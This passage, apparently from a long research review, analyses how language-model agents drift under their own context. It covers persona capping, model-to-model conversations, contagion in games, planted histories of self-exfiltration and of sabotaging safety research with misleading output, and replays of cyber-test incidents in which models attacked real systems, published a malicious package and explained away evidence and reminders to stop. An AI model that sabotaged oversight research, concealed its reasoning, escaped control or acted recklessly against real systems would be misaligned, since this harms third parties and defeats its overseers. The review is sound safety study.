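Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of positions from both ordinary and role-played answers, which is roughly the average for ordinary answers. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assigned the models a persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without reducing performance on four tests of other abilities. Anthropic's plain-language summary puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent.

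These were single jailbreak prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how well capping prevents gradual drift. The evidence for that comes from the replayed conversations. In one, the original Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the user's distress and encouraged contact with other people.

Capping shows that the model's internal position affects its behaviour, but not whether earlier replies affect that position, because the cap applies at every turn. Capping only the first seven turns, with the same user messages, could help test this. If the model then drifted less from the eighth turn on than it does without a cap, the likely reason would be the more Assistant-like replies in its context.

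### Conversations without a human

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the model writes everything after the opening instruction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 that were told they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and had not trained the model to behave this way.

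*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares conversations between copies of a model to a game in which an AI repeatedly copies its own picture and ends up with a caricature. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) summarize the idea as each copy returning a slightly stronger version of what it just read, so that a small bias grows with every turn.

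Probability theory does not rule out such a consistent change. The martingale result concerns only the average weight of each persona, and a single persona can behave differently at turn 30 than at turn 1. A warm and curious character might nearly always end up exchanging blessings if nobody gives it anything else to do. Each copy also reads the other's words as messages from a user, so neither is simply continuing its own text.

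The lack of a task seems to matter a great deal. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where the model did have a task or a role. In one of these, Opus 4 began in a harmful role, planning a hidden criminal network, but the long conversation led it out of that role and it ended with phrases from Zen Buddhism.

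Later models drift towards different end states. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji (57 per cent). Mythos Preview ended 55 per cent of its conversations in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop talking. This suggests that training can change or remove a particular end state, but that a model without an outside goal still tends to fall into some kind of loop.

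Out of curiosity, Anthropic also ran a test that better isolates the model's own contribution. A user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model usually began a story or a series of fun facts and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story gained a cast of 11 animals and a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Since the user's messages never changed, the characters at turn 60 could only have come from the model's earlier replies. This is clear self-conditioning over a long conversation, but it was harmless and did not last. The replies eventually shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

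Ko and Geiping studied conversations with more content by having models debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They used embeddings to track how the text changed. Conversations between copies started out similar but moved to a distinctive end point for each model. Selected debates reached comparable end points when repeated, and each model still had a distinctive end point when neither side had a position to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, tended to comment on the conversation itself, which Anthropic also found in half of that model's free conversations.

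Ko and Geiping found that repeated runs ended up in similar places, which suggests that the model's general tendencies outweigh small early differences. If one bad step could decide the course of a run, two runs that differed only in that step should end up in different places. The researchers also found that models talking to copies of themselves settled at a steady level of support for a claim instead of growing more extreme. They did not plant a lapse and look for lasting effects, so a rare but decisive lapse remains possible.

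Where a model ended up depended on its partner. Ko and Geiping measured this on a scale where 0 is the model's end point when talking with a copy of itself and 1 is its partner's end point when talking with its own copy. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 and Claude Haiku only to 0.27. Models paired with Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the other party's text strongly influenced the model, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

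### Games between several models

Interacting with other models can also make a model more antisocial. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, three models played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying the others. The players chatted briefly before each choice. Before and after the game, they answered yes-or-no questions that tested for 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others for gain).

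The experimenters followed a player with a standard prompt. In some games its opponents had the same prompt, and in others one had a malicious prompt and one a benevolent prompt. The table shows how much the player's Machiavellianism score changed, in percentage points. The last two columns are for games in which the experimenters repeated the system prompt before every turn, either alone or with a statement of a value the model had endorsed before the game.

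| Model | Opponents with the same prompt | Malicious and benevolent opponents | Mixed opponents, prompt repeated | Mixed opponents, prompt and value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Llama's score rose by 36 points with mixed opponents but only 6 with similar ones, a change too small to be statistically reliable. The player's own prompt was the same in both cases, so the opponents must have caused most of the difference. The player's own betrayals may have added to it, but the experiment did not vary them separately from the other players' moves, which were also in the context. Contagion was far from universal across models, since gpt-oss hardly changed and Qwen became less Machiavellian until the experimenters repeated its prompt.

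Repeating the prompt made matters worse, whereas a similar remedy had helped in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The difference may be due to the wording. The standard prompt began by telling the model that it was "a competitive game player", so each repetition may have encouraged it to play more ruthlessly. If so, the result is weaker evidence against fading instructions as an explanation than it first appears.

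The added statements were simple, for example that it is important to treat other people with kindness and respect. They gave better results than the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons across traits and models. A few words about values canceled most of the change, which suggests that the players' new traits were not deeply entrenched after five rounds. But the scores come from questionnaires, and a model whose answers favor kindness may still betray its opponents in the next game.

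## Tests that hand an agent a history of misbehaviour

Continuation evaluations test what a model does rather than how it describes itself. The model under test takes over partway through a trajectory in which an agent, usually another model, has misbehaved. It may continue the misbehaviour, report it and repair the damage, or continue the task without repairing the damage.

Recent models seldom continue outright sabotage in these tests, but several keep pursuing a goal that another agent drifted into. Most of the tests use a history that the tested model did not write, and a model may treat its own misconduct differently.

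### An escape already under way

Anthropic reported an early result of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4. The result concerned self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a server outside its developer's control. Opus 4 generally kept going if it believed that it had already begun a viable attempt, or that it had escaped and was trying to earn money. It was much less likely to start an attempt, which Anthropic saw only a few times, generally when the model was about to undergo clearly harmful retraining and could send a copy of itself to an outside group set up to keep it safe.

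In the published example, the history came from the system prompt and a file of notes rather than from earlier turns. According to the system prompt, the model had exfiltrated its weights and was running on a rented server, and Anthropic had not authorised any of this. The prompt also included an instruction to carry on and the location of the notes, which covered the model's previous efforts. Opus 4 read the notes and followed them without questioning whether it should.

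Anthropic interpreted this as too much deference to the user, who in this case was a past instance of the model. On this reading, Opus 4 obeyed its own notes for the same reason it obeyed harmful system prompts. This differs from a model inferring that it has a bad character from its own bad conduct, and it would be especially risky after compaction. If the agent that falsified a test at step 40 had written "mark failing tests as passed" in its notes, it might later treat the note as an order even though the falsification was no longer in its context.

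The prompt contains both a history and an instruction to carry on, so the example can't separate their effects. *History Anchors* showed that, for some models, being told to stay consistent with a harmful history matters far more than the history itself, so the instruction may explain much of what Opus 4 did. A better test would describe the escape and then ask for something neutral, such as a summary of the files on the server.

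Anthropic also found that its ordinary training had not substantially penalised this behaviour. It added targeted training very late, and the final model still largely behaved this way. If training rarely places a model in the middle of misconduct, the model may get little practice at stopping.

### Sabotaging safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a more systematic test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026. In each of the 297 scenarios, the model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and must complete a task without human help. The scenarios vary in the research's purpose and method, and in whether the research threatens the model's continued operation.

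*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier set of these scenarios worked. A second model plays the users and invents the results of tool calls, in a setting that imitates Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The task might be to generate training data that will make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the research will change the model under test, giving that model a possible motive to do the work badly.

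In the unprompted version of the 2026 test, the model starts the task from scratch. For the continuation version, a separate model wrote realistic trajectories in which an agent reasons about sabotaging the research and begins to do so. UK AISI cut these off at various points, presented them to the tested model as its own work so far, and assessed whether it exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it. The table gives the results as percentages.

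| Model | Sabotage when starting fresh | Active continuation of sabotage | Continuations with misleading output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 | 7 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column shows how often a model reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but presented its work as benign, counting only continuations in which the history already contained such reasoning. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the other models. It may have learned concealment from the histories along with sabotage, but then the other models should have learned it too. The absolute numbers are small, since 65 per cent of 7 per cent is fewer than 5 in every 100 histories.

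The tendency to continue sabotage can change considerably during development. According to Anthropic, an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent. Anthropic called the problem "a fairly narrow weakness" because the model had become better at resisting prefills aimed at ordinary misuse, such as help with weapons. UK AISI later repeated its tests with more realistic environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports UK AISI's finding that Opus 5 also rarely continued sabotage.

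A model that doesn't actively continue the sabotage may still leave it uncorrected, finishing the task honestly but never mentioning it. The agent with the falsified test would then take 360 honest steps that rely on a false result.

The models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. They seldom mentioned that they might be in one during the continuation runs, with rates of 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, 2.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 3.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. But when UK AISI asked them directly, all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use.

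### What the continuation rate says about loop gain

Mythos Preview never sabotaged research when it started fresh but did so in 7 per cent of cases after a history of sabotage, which suggests that such a history makes sabotage more likely. In the fresh runs, the model works on similar tasks, and its history contains only its own honest steps. These runs are only a rough control, because the histories differ in who wrote them as well as in what they contain.

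The 7 per cent figure counts runs rather than steps, and each history may contain several acts of sabotage, so the figure is not the loop gain. If each history contained five acts, and a model that carried on committed ten more before the run ended, each history would lead to an average of 0.7 further acts, or 0.14 for each earlier act. In the simple loop model, one act leads to g/(1 − g) further acts, so g would be about 0.12. If each history contained only one act, g would be about 0.41. The overall rates combine histories cut at different points, so they do not show how the amount of earlier sabotage affects the outcome. A longer run might also allow far more than ten further acts.

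An average of 7 per cent could also mean either that every history carries a small risk or that a few scenarios lead to sabotage nearly every time. The second pattern would be more worrying, because an agent caught in one of those scenarios would be unlikely to recover by chance. To measure entrenchment, which is a separate question, an experimenter would have to correct the models that continued and see how often they relapsed.

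A self-reinforcing loop also needs a first lapse, and the unprompted tests found none, but the true rate could still be above zero. If each of the 297 scenarios ran once, a model with a 1 per cent chance of sabotaging each one would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no sabotage. These tests also measure deliberate sabotage of safety research, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent falsifies a test to finish a difficult job.

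The low continuation rates are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona mixture. A history that states an intention to sabotage is very strong evidence of a misaligned persona, so a model that inferred its character from the context alone should continue the sabotage almost every time. The rates may be low because training keeps models close to the Assistant persona whatever the context contains, or because models detect that someone else wrote the history.

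### Whether the model knows that the text is foreign

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They gave models trajectories containing egregious misconduct, let the models continue from there, and then asked whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not in 88 per cent of cases.

This figure has no control for false positives. Measuring how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misconduct would have required transcripts in which it had misbehaved just as badly, which are hard to obtain. A model that denied responsibility for anything shameful would score equally well without recognising who wrote the transcript.

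Other results from the same experimenters make this a serious possibility. On ordinary programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the trajectories, including most of its own successful ones. Some models also relied on accidental clues. The testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answers.

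To remove the influence of bad conduct, Wang and colleagues tested harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent video games or blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 such questions and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then altered the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an entire earlier reply to support one of the two options. They measured detection by asking the model whether any of the text was not its own, and resistance by checking whether it abandoned the position in the altered text.

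When the altered text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on which part the experimenters had altered. It never flagged its own unaltered text. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95 per cent of cases of altered reasoning, so the lower figures are not the limit of its ability.

Across all the models, detecting foreign text had almost no correlation with resisting it (r = 0.08). After a false earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without calling the text foreign in 28 per cent of cases, and called the text foreign but followed it anyway in 4 per cent. When the experimenters instead altered the opening of its answer, these figures were 12 per cent and 28 per cent.

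Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's preference, and in every model the odds of resistance were at least six times higher when it did.

This distinction affects how to interpret the low sabotage rates. Models that stop because they recognise that they didn't write the history might well continue misconduct of their own, whereas if they stop because sabotage goes against their usual dispositions, those dispositions should also help them stop after their own lapses. The preference results favour the second explanation, although returning to a favourite kind of video game is very different from abandoning a half-finished sabotage attempt.

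Models also seldom voice their suspicions. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations with text from other sources. When asked, several of 14 models could tell the replaced turns from the originals much better than chance. When told only to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. This suggests that explicit recognition is not usually why a model changes course, though the replaced text could still affect the behaviour of a model that doesn't mention it.

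### Its own misconduct or a stranger's

There are reasons to expect a model to follow its own misconduct more readily than misconduct from another source. Its own text has no unfamiliar style to arouse suspicion, and Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model had generated itself changed its decisions more than handwritten ones. When a model misbehaves without a planted history, the situation has also already led it to misbehave once, and its own justification is often in the context. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models judged actions more favourably when the actions appeared to be their own.

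Real lapses, however, are likely to be milder than those in a purpose-written history. An agent that briefly cuts a corner may also keep reminding itself of its proper task in its reasoning, whereas a model told to write a sabotage trajectory has no reason to include such reminders.

Anthropic has some evidence that it matters which model wrote the history an agent continues, but the evidence doesn't show the direction of the effect. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them just before that action. It then had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive in sessions from either source, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model had written them. Because the sessions stop before the destructive action, they test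 the influence of a model's style and working habits rather than its misconduct.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Experiments on goal drift allow a more direct comparison between a model's own history and another model's. Goal drift means that an agent gradually departs from the goal in its system prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Technical Report* by having a model manage stocks for a fictional firm, one quarter at a time. In the system prompt, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both aims.

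They measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal with the share it invested in an undisturbed baseline run:

drift through actions = baseline share − share in the test run.

If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its score was 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measured whether it failed to sell unsuitable stocks it already held.

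In one setting, the agent received news articles and emails that argued for the opposite goal but didn't order it to switch. With a simple system prompt, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The scores were much lower when the prompt told the models to completely ignore the other goal. The results don't isolate self-conditioning, because the simulation sent the agent approving articles once it began to drift. This created a feedback loop in the environment, separate from any effect of the agent's own text.

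Arike and colleagues learned more from a second setting, in which the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to low emissions. Its early steps were correct when it took them, but repeating them after the switch was wrong. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, and showed only slight drift through inaction. In general, models were more likely to keep the stocks from the first phase than to buy more of them.

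To test whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. With one exception, drift was much lower than before, so context length explains little of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with meaningless sentences. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which is consistent with the agents copying the pattern in their context. Most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, and they call this evidence only suggestive. Replacing the tool calls also removed every example of correct tool use, which could have caused some of the failures.

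Finally, Arike and colleagues swapped the histories, so that GPT-4o mini continued from a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet from one written by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's text than after its own. Sonnet made some unsuitable investments after GPT-4o mini's text, which it never did after its own. Both agents had pursued the same temporary goal in the first phase, so the difference must come from how they pursued it. Arike and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's reasoning contained useful reminders of the main goal.

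A history from another model helped one model and harmed the other. If this result is sound, whether the history was the model's own mattered less than how carefully the model that wrote it had reasoned. But few of the individual differences were statistically significant, and each model still behaved more like itself than like the other.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models largely pass the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave several of them the profit goal and 30 steps of pressure to invest in low-emission companies. All kept to the goal apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each of the other models continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifted runs for ten steps.

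Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before acting did better on the whole. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their thinking modes usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Since every model continued the same run by GPT-4o mini, a different run might have produced a different ranking.

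Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with profit as the final goal. GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step emissions phase and ten further steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old low-emission stocks.

Their measure of drift explains why this mattered so much. If the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is simply

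drift = unsuitable holdings ÷ total holdings.

Suppose an agent inherits $80 million of unsuitable stocks and $20 million of suitable ones, for a score of 0.8. It then buys another $20 million of suitable stocks and sells nothing. Its score is still 0.67, although every purchase was right. The inherited portfolio can keep the score high even if the inherited text has no influence on new purchases. But the system prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings, so an agent that left the old stocks alone failed to follow instructions. An agent that inherits a falsified test log could fail in the same way, by testing honestly from then on but never correcting the log.

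The effects were weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the messages urged it to treat the sickest first. When given a history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent can also reorder a queue without selling anything first, so past mistakes may be easier to undo.

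One of their experiments used the model's own history. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters edited the original system prompt to ask for low emissions, without telling the model. In the transcript the model now read, it appeared to have ignored its instructions from the beginning. Because the model had written all of those steps itself, an unfamiliar writing style could not reveal the test. This avoids the main weakness of the sabotage tests, although investing for profit is hardly misbehaviour in itself.

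Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely. The messages during this phase also contained arguments for profit, so the history was not the only influence on the models that failed to switch.

The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had adopted GPT-4o mini's drift but readily abandoned the pattern in its own history. One would expect the opposite if a model's own conduct always influenced it more than another model's, although the two tests differ in the direction of the goals as well as in which model produced the history. Thinking helped Sonnet 4.5 switch goals when the history was its own, but not when it took over from GPT-4o mini in the shorter goal-switching test, with a 16-step first phase. Reasoning before acting therefore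 does not reliably stop a model from continuing the pattern it inherits.

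## Cyber-test incidents replayed from their transcripts

In most continuation tests, the tested model continues a transcript containing misconduct that it did not commit. Anthropic could avoid this problem after several of its models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The transcripts contained the models' own misconduct, and researchers could stop a run at any point to question the model or edit a step and let the run continue.

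Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these experiments. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 became less willing to admit that it might be doing real harm, and a few turns of its own activity made an instruction to stop less effective. But the experiments lack some important controls, and a plain statement of fact stopped the original line of attack.

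### Four tests with an open internet connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a secret piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic's released models have. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

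- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python users get their software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into a third party's system after its own target had shut down.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting an account. It did so in four separate runs, of which Anthropic studied the most aggressive in depth.
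- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had kept saying that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and identified two faults in their behaviour. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Either fault could be a constant trait that affects step 10 as much as step 1,000. But if a model's earlier conclusions distort how it interprets later evidence, its biased reasoning is a form of self-conditioning.

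METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's staff, but had published no findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, relied only on Anthropic's August risk report.

### How the Mythos 5 run changed

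The Mythos 5 run lasted about 1,880 actions. The model reached the internet at action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. It then spent more than 1,300 actions on obstacles such as registering an account, and published the package at around action 1,400. The most harmful acts came late because the plan took a long time to carry out, so their timing is not evidence that the model was becoming more willing to do harm.

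The model's judgments about whether its environment was real are more revealing. At action 81, it wrote that a web page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading the package to the real repository would be wrong, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners later installed the package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

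To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh instance of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly called new evidence real in about 1 per cent of cases, described it as part of the simulation in 72 per cent, and did not address the question in 27 per cent.

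The fresh instances lacked the history, but they also answered a direct question, whereas the model's comments during the run were spontaneous. This second difference can't easily explain the whole gap, because even if the model, when asked, would have said that every result it was silent on (27 per cent) was real, the total would be only 28 per cent. But the fresh instances also hadn't read the task prompt, so they had never seen the statement that there was no internet access. A better control would show a fresh instance the prompt and one tool result, without the steps in between.

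A test of Anthropic's monitor, another Claude model that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's reasoning. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's chain of thought, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the messages, tool calls and tool results. The written reasoning was therefore persuasive enough to change how another model judged the same actions. Reading that reasoning back may have had a similar effect on Mythos 5, although judging a transcript is a different task from continuing one.

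Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The table gives the approximate share of answers that acknowledged a possible real-world impact.

| Point in the run | Acknowledged possible impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it settled on the plan, near action 70 | 88% |
| Until about action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first compaction, near action 870 | 5–25% |
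| Between the two compactions, including publication | near 0% |
| Just after the second compaction, near action 1,690 | 40% |
| From there to the end | 30% |

The prompt's false statement about internet access can help explain why the model called its surroundings simulated at all. But the model received that statement before the run began, so it does little to explain the fall from 88 per cent to nearly zero. New evidence does little to explain the fall either, since most of the tool results looked real to fresh instances.

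The answers may also have depended on what the model was doing when the question came. Near action 70, it recognised the risk while planning to publish malicious software, which would obviously affect other people if the internet was real. Near action 250, it was mostly looking for an email provider. But it hardly ever recognised the risk around action 1,400, when it actually published the package.

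All of these answers come from a single run. Asking the same question many times measures that run more precisely but doesn't show what would happen in others. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They found a similar trend in 25 simulated continuations of a separate incident, even though the tool results in most of them pointed the other way.

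The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that the operators would not read its reply, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than just after other actions (13 against 17 per cent), but this difference is too small to show that misconduct made it rationalise.

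When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead. The question contained no new evidence about the target, so a Bayesian reasoner should not have changed its estimate predictably in either direction. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because Anthropic asked the second question only of instances that had just admitted a risk, and answers that vary at random will tend to be less extreme the second time.

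### Two compactions with opposite effects

The model's answers about real-world impact jumped at the two compactions, when its context changed but the outside world did not. The answers therefore depended on how the context described the situation, as well as on the situation itself. But a compaction changes the model's own reasoning, the tool results and the length of the context at once, so the jumps don't show which of these mattered.

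Anthropic notes the discontinuities but doesn't trace them to particular lines in the summaries. One possible explanation is that the first summary recorded the simulation as settled fact and left out the model's earlier doubts, while the second omitted or softened that conclusion. Something similar happened in the separate incident that Järviniemi and colleagues examined, where the summary described real people as "personas".

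An experimenter could test this explanation by removing the line in the model's summary that calls the internet simulated. If acknowledgement were near zero with the line and 40 per cent without it, that single conclusion in the model's notes would account for the difference.

Compaction affected the model's actions less than its stated view of the risk. The model had just started work on another malicious package when the second compaction raised acknowledgement to 40 per cent, and it was still preparing that package when the session timed out. The plan therefore survived two compactions, even though they moved the model's stated view of the risk in opposite directions. This makes it doubtful that the attack continued only because the model believed it was in a simulation.

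### Evidence that changed the model's words but not its actions

Anthropic tested that possibility by resuming the transcript from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At each point, researchers changed or added a tool result to make the internet look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, for example by including real or fake certificate information. They then let the model continue for five turns.

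At action 67, the evidence of a real system made the model more likely to say that its target might be real, from about 11 to 88 per cent of replays. But its behaviour hardly changed. It acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in about 45 per cent of replays, whether the added evidence was real, fake or absent. At action 58, that rate stayed between 74 and 89 per cent.

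These results count against a simple loop in which the model convinces itself that everything is simulated and then acts on that belief. If it did, changing the stated belief would have changed its actions. The results also show that the model was willing to leave its sandbox before it had a record of harmful acts to continue. However, a model can say that something might be real without believing it, and this one sometimes hedged by calling its surroundings either the real internet or a very complete simulation.

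The model's behaviour did change when researchers added a clearer statement to a tool result, saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In these replays, it never uploaded the package by its original route, which it now knew to be harmful. In 22 per cent of them, though, it kept to its broader plan and looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

Blocking an action was less reliable. In a few replays, Anthropic blocked Mythos 5's actions with the filter that screens dangerous actions in its coding product. The model often tried a similar action and was blocked again, but Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its real target after a block.

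### The momentum effect

In Anthropic's most direct test of self-conditioning, researchers inserted a user message near points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. This reminder limited the model to the systems named in its task and included the instruction "Do not interact with any other system". The researchers varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the start of the replay.

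| Turns between the reminder and the replay | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it also contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

The intervening turns must have come from the original run, which had no reminder. If the model had written them after reading the reminder, about 90 per cent of replays would have stopped at the first turn, and the share could not have fallen to 40 per cent. The edited transcript therefore made it look as if the model had received an order and ignored it for up to three turns.

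This makes the result more interesting as evidence of self-conditioning, because apparent disobedience in the context went along with further disobedience. It also makes the result less typical of ordinary runs. Suppose each figure in the table is the chance of stopping at the next turn. In a run that received the reminder and then continued freely, the share still going after four turns would be

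0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.60 ≈ 1.5 per cent.

The true share would probably be higher, since runs that continue despite a fresh reminder are likely to be unusually resistant to correction. Even so, most runs would never get far enough for momentum to build up.

The experiment also lacks a control with neutral turns in between. Adding the model's own activity moves the reminder further back, so the effect could come from distance rather than disobedience. Position also seemed to matter in the tests of many-shot jailbreaks, where a late refusal protected models better than early ones. But three turns is a short distance for a model that has to remember its task for hundreds of turns, and length alone explained little of the drift in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation.

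A suitable control would replace the intervening turns with harmless ones of the same length, such as reading files on the assigned target. If the model still stopped in 90 per cent of replays, its apparent disobedience would be the likely cause of the drop. If it stopped in only 40 per cent, distance alone could explain the drop. A third version could use harmful turns written by another model, to test whether it matters that the model wrote the text itself.

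The drop in the stopping rate also shrinks with each intervening turn, from 35 percentage points for the first to 10 for the second and 5 for the third. Four data points are too few to establish a curve, but they show no sign of a loop that gains strength with every turn. After three turns, the reminder still stopped 40 per cent of replays, compared with none without it.

### The internal research model

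The internal research model thought much more about what was real. After its target shut down, it wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and ran several tests before concluding that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Some of the evidence supported this conclusion, such as replies that returned too quickly for a real connection.

When fresh instances saw the evidence from this period one piece at a time, they judged 66 per cent of it to be real. In its own reasoning, the model had classed 31 per cent as real, 24 per cent as ambiguous and 38 per cent as simulated, and left 7 per cent undecided. This gap is less convincing than the one for Mythos 5, because the model's own figure would have been 62 per cent if a direct question had pushed every ambiguous or undecided case towards "real".

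The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 per cent of replays of this period. The mistake was therefore the usual outcome in this situation, and an unlucky sentence early in the model's deliberation is not needed to explain it. An experimenter could continue both the replays in which the model reached this conclusion and those in which it did not, to see how much the conclusion itself affected the attacks that followed.

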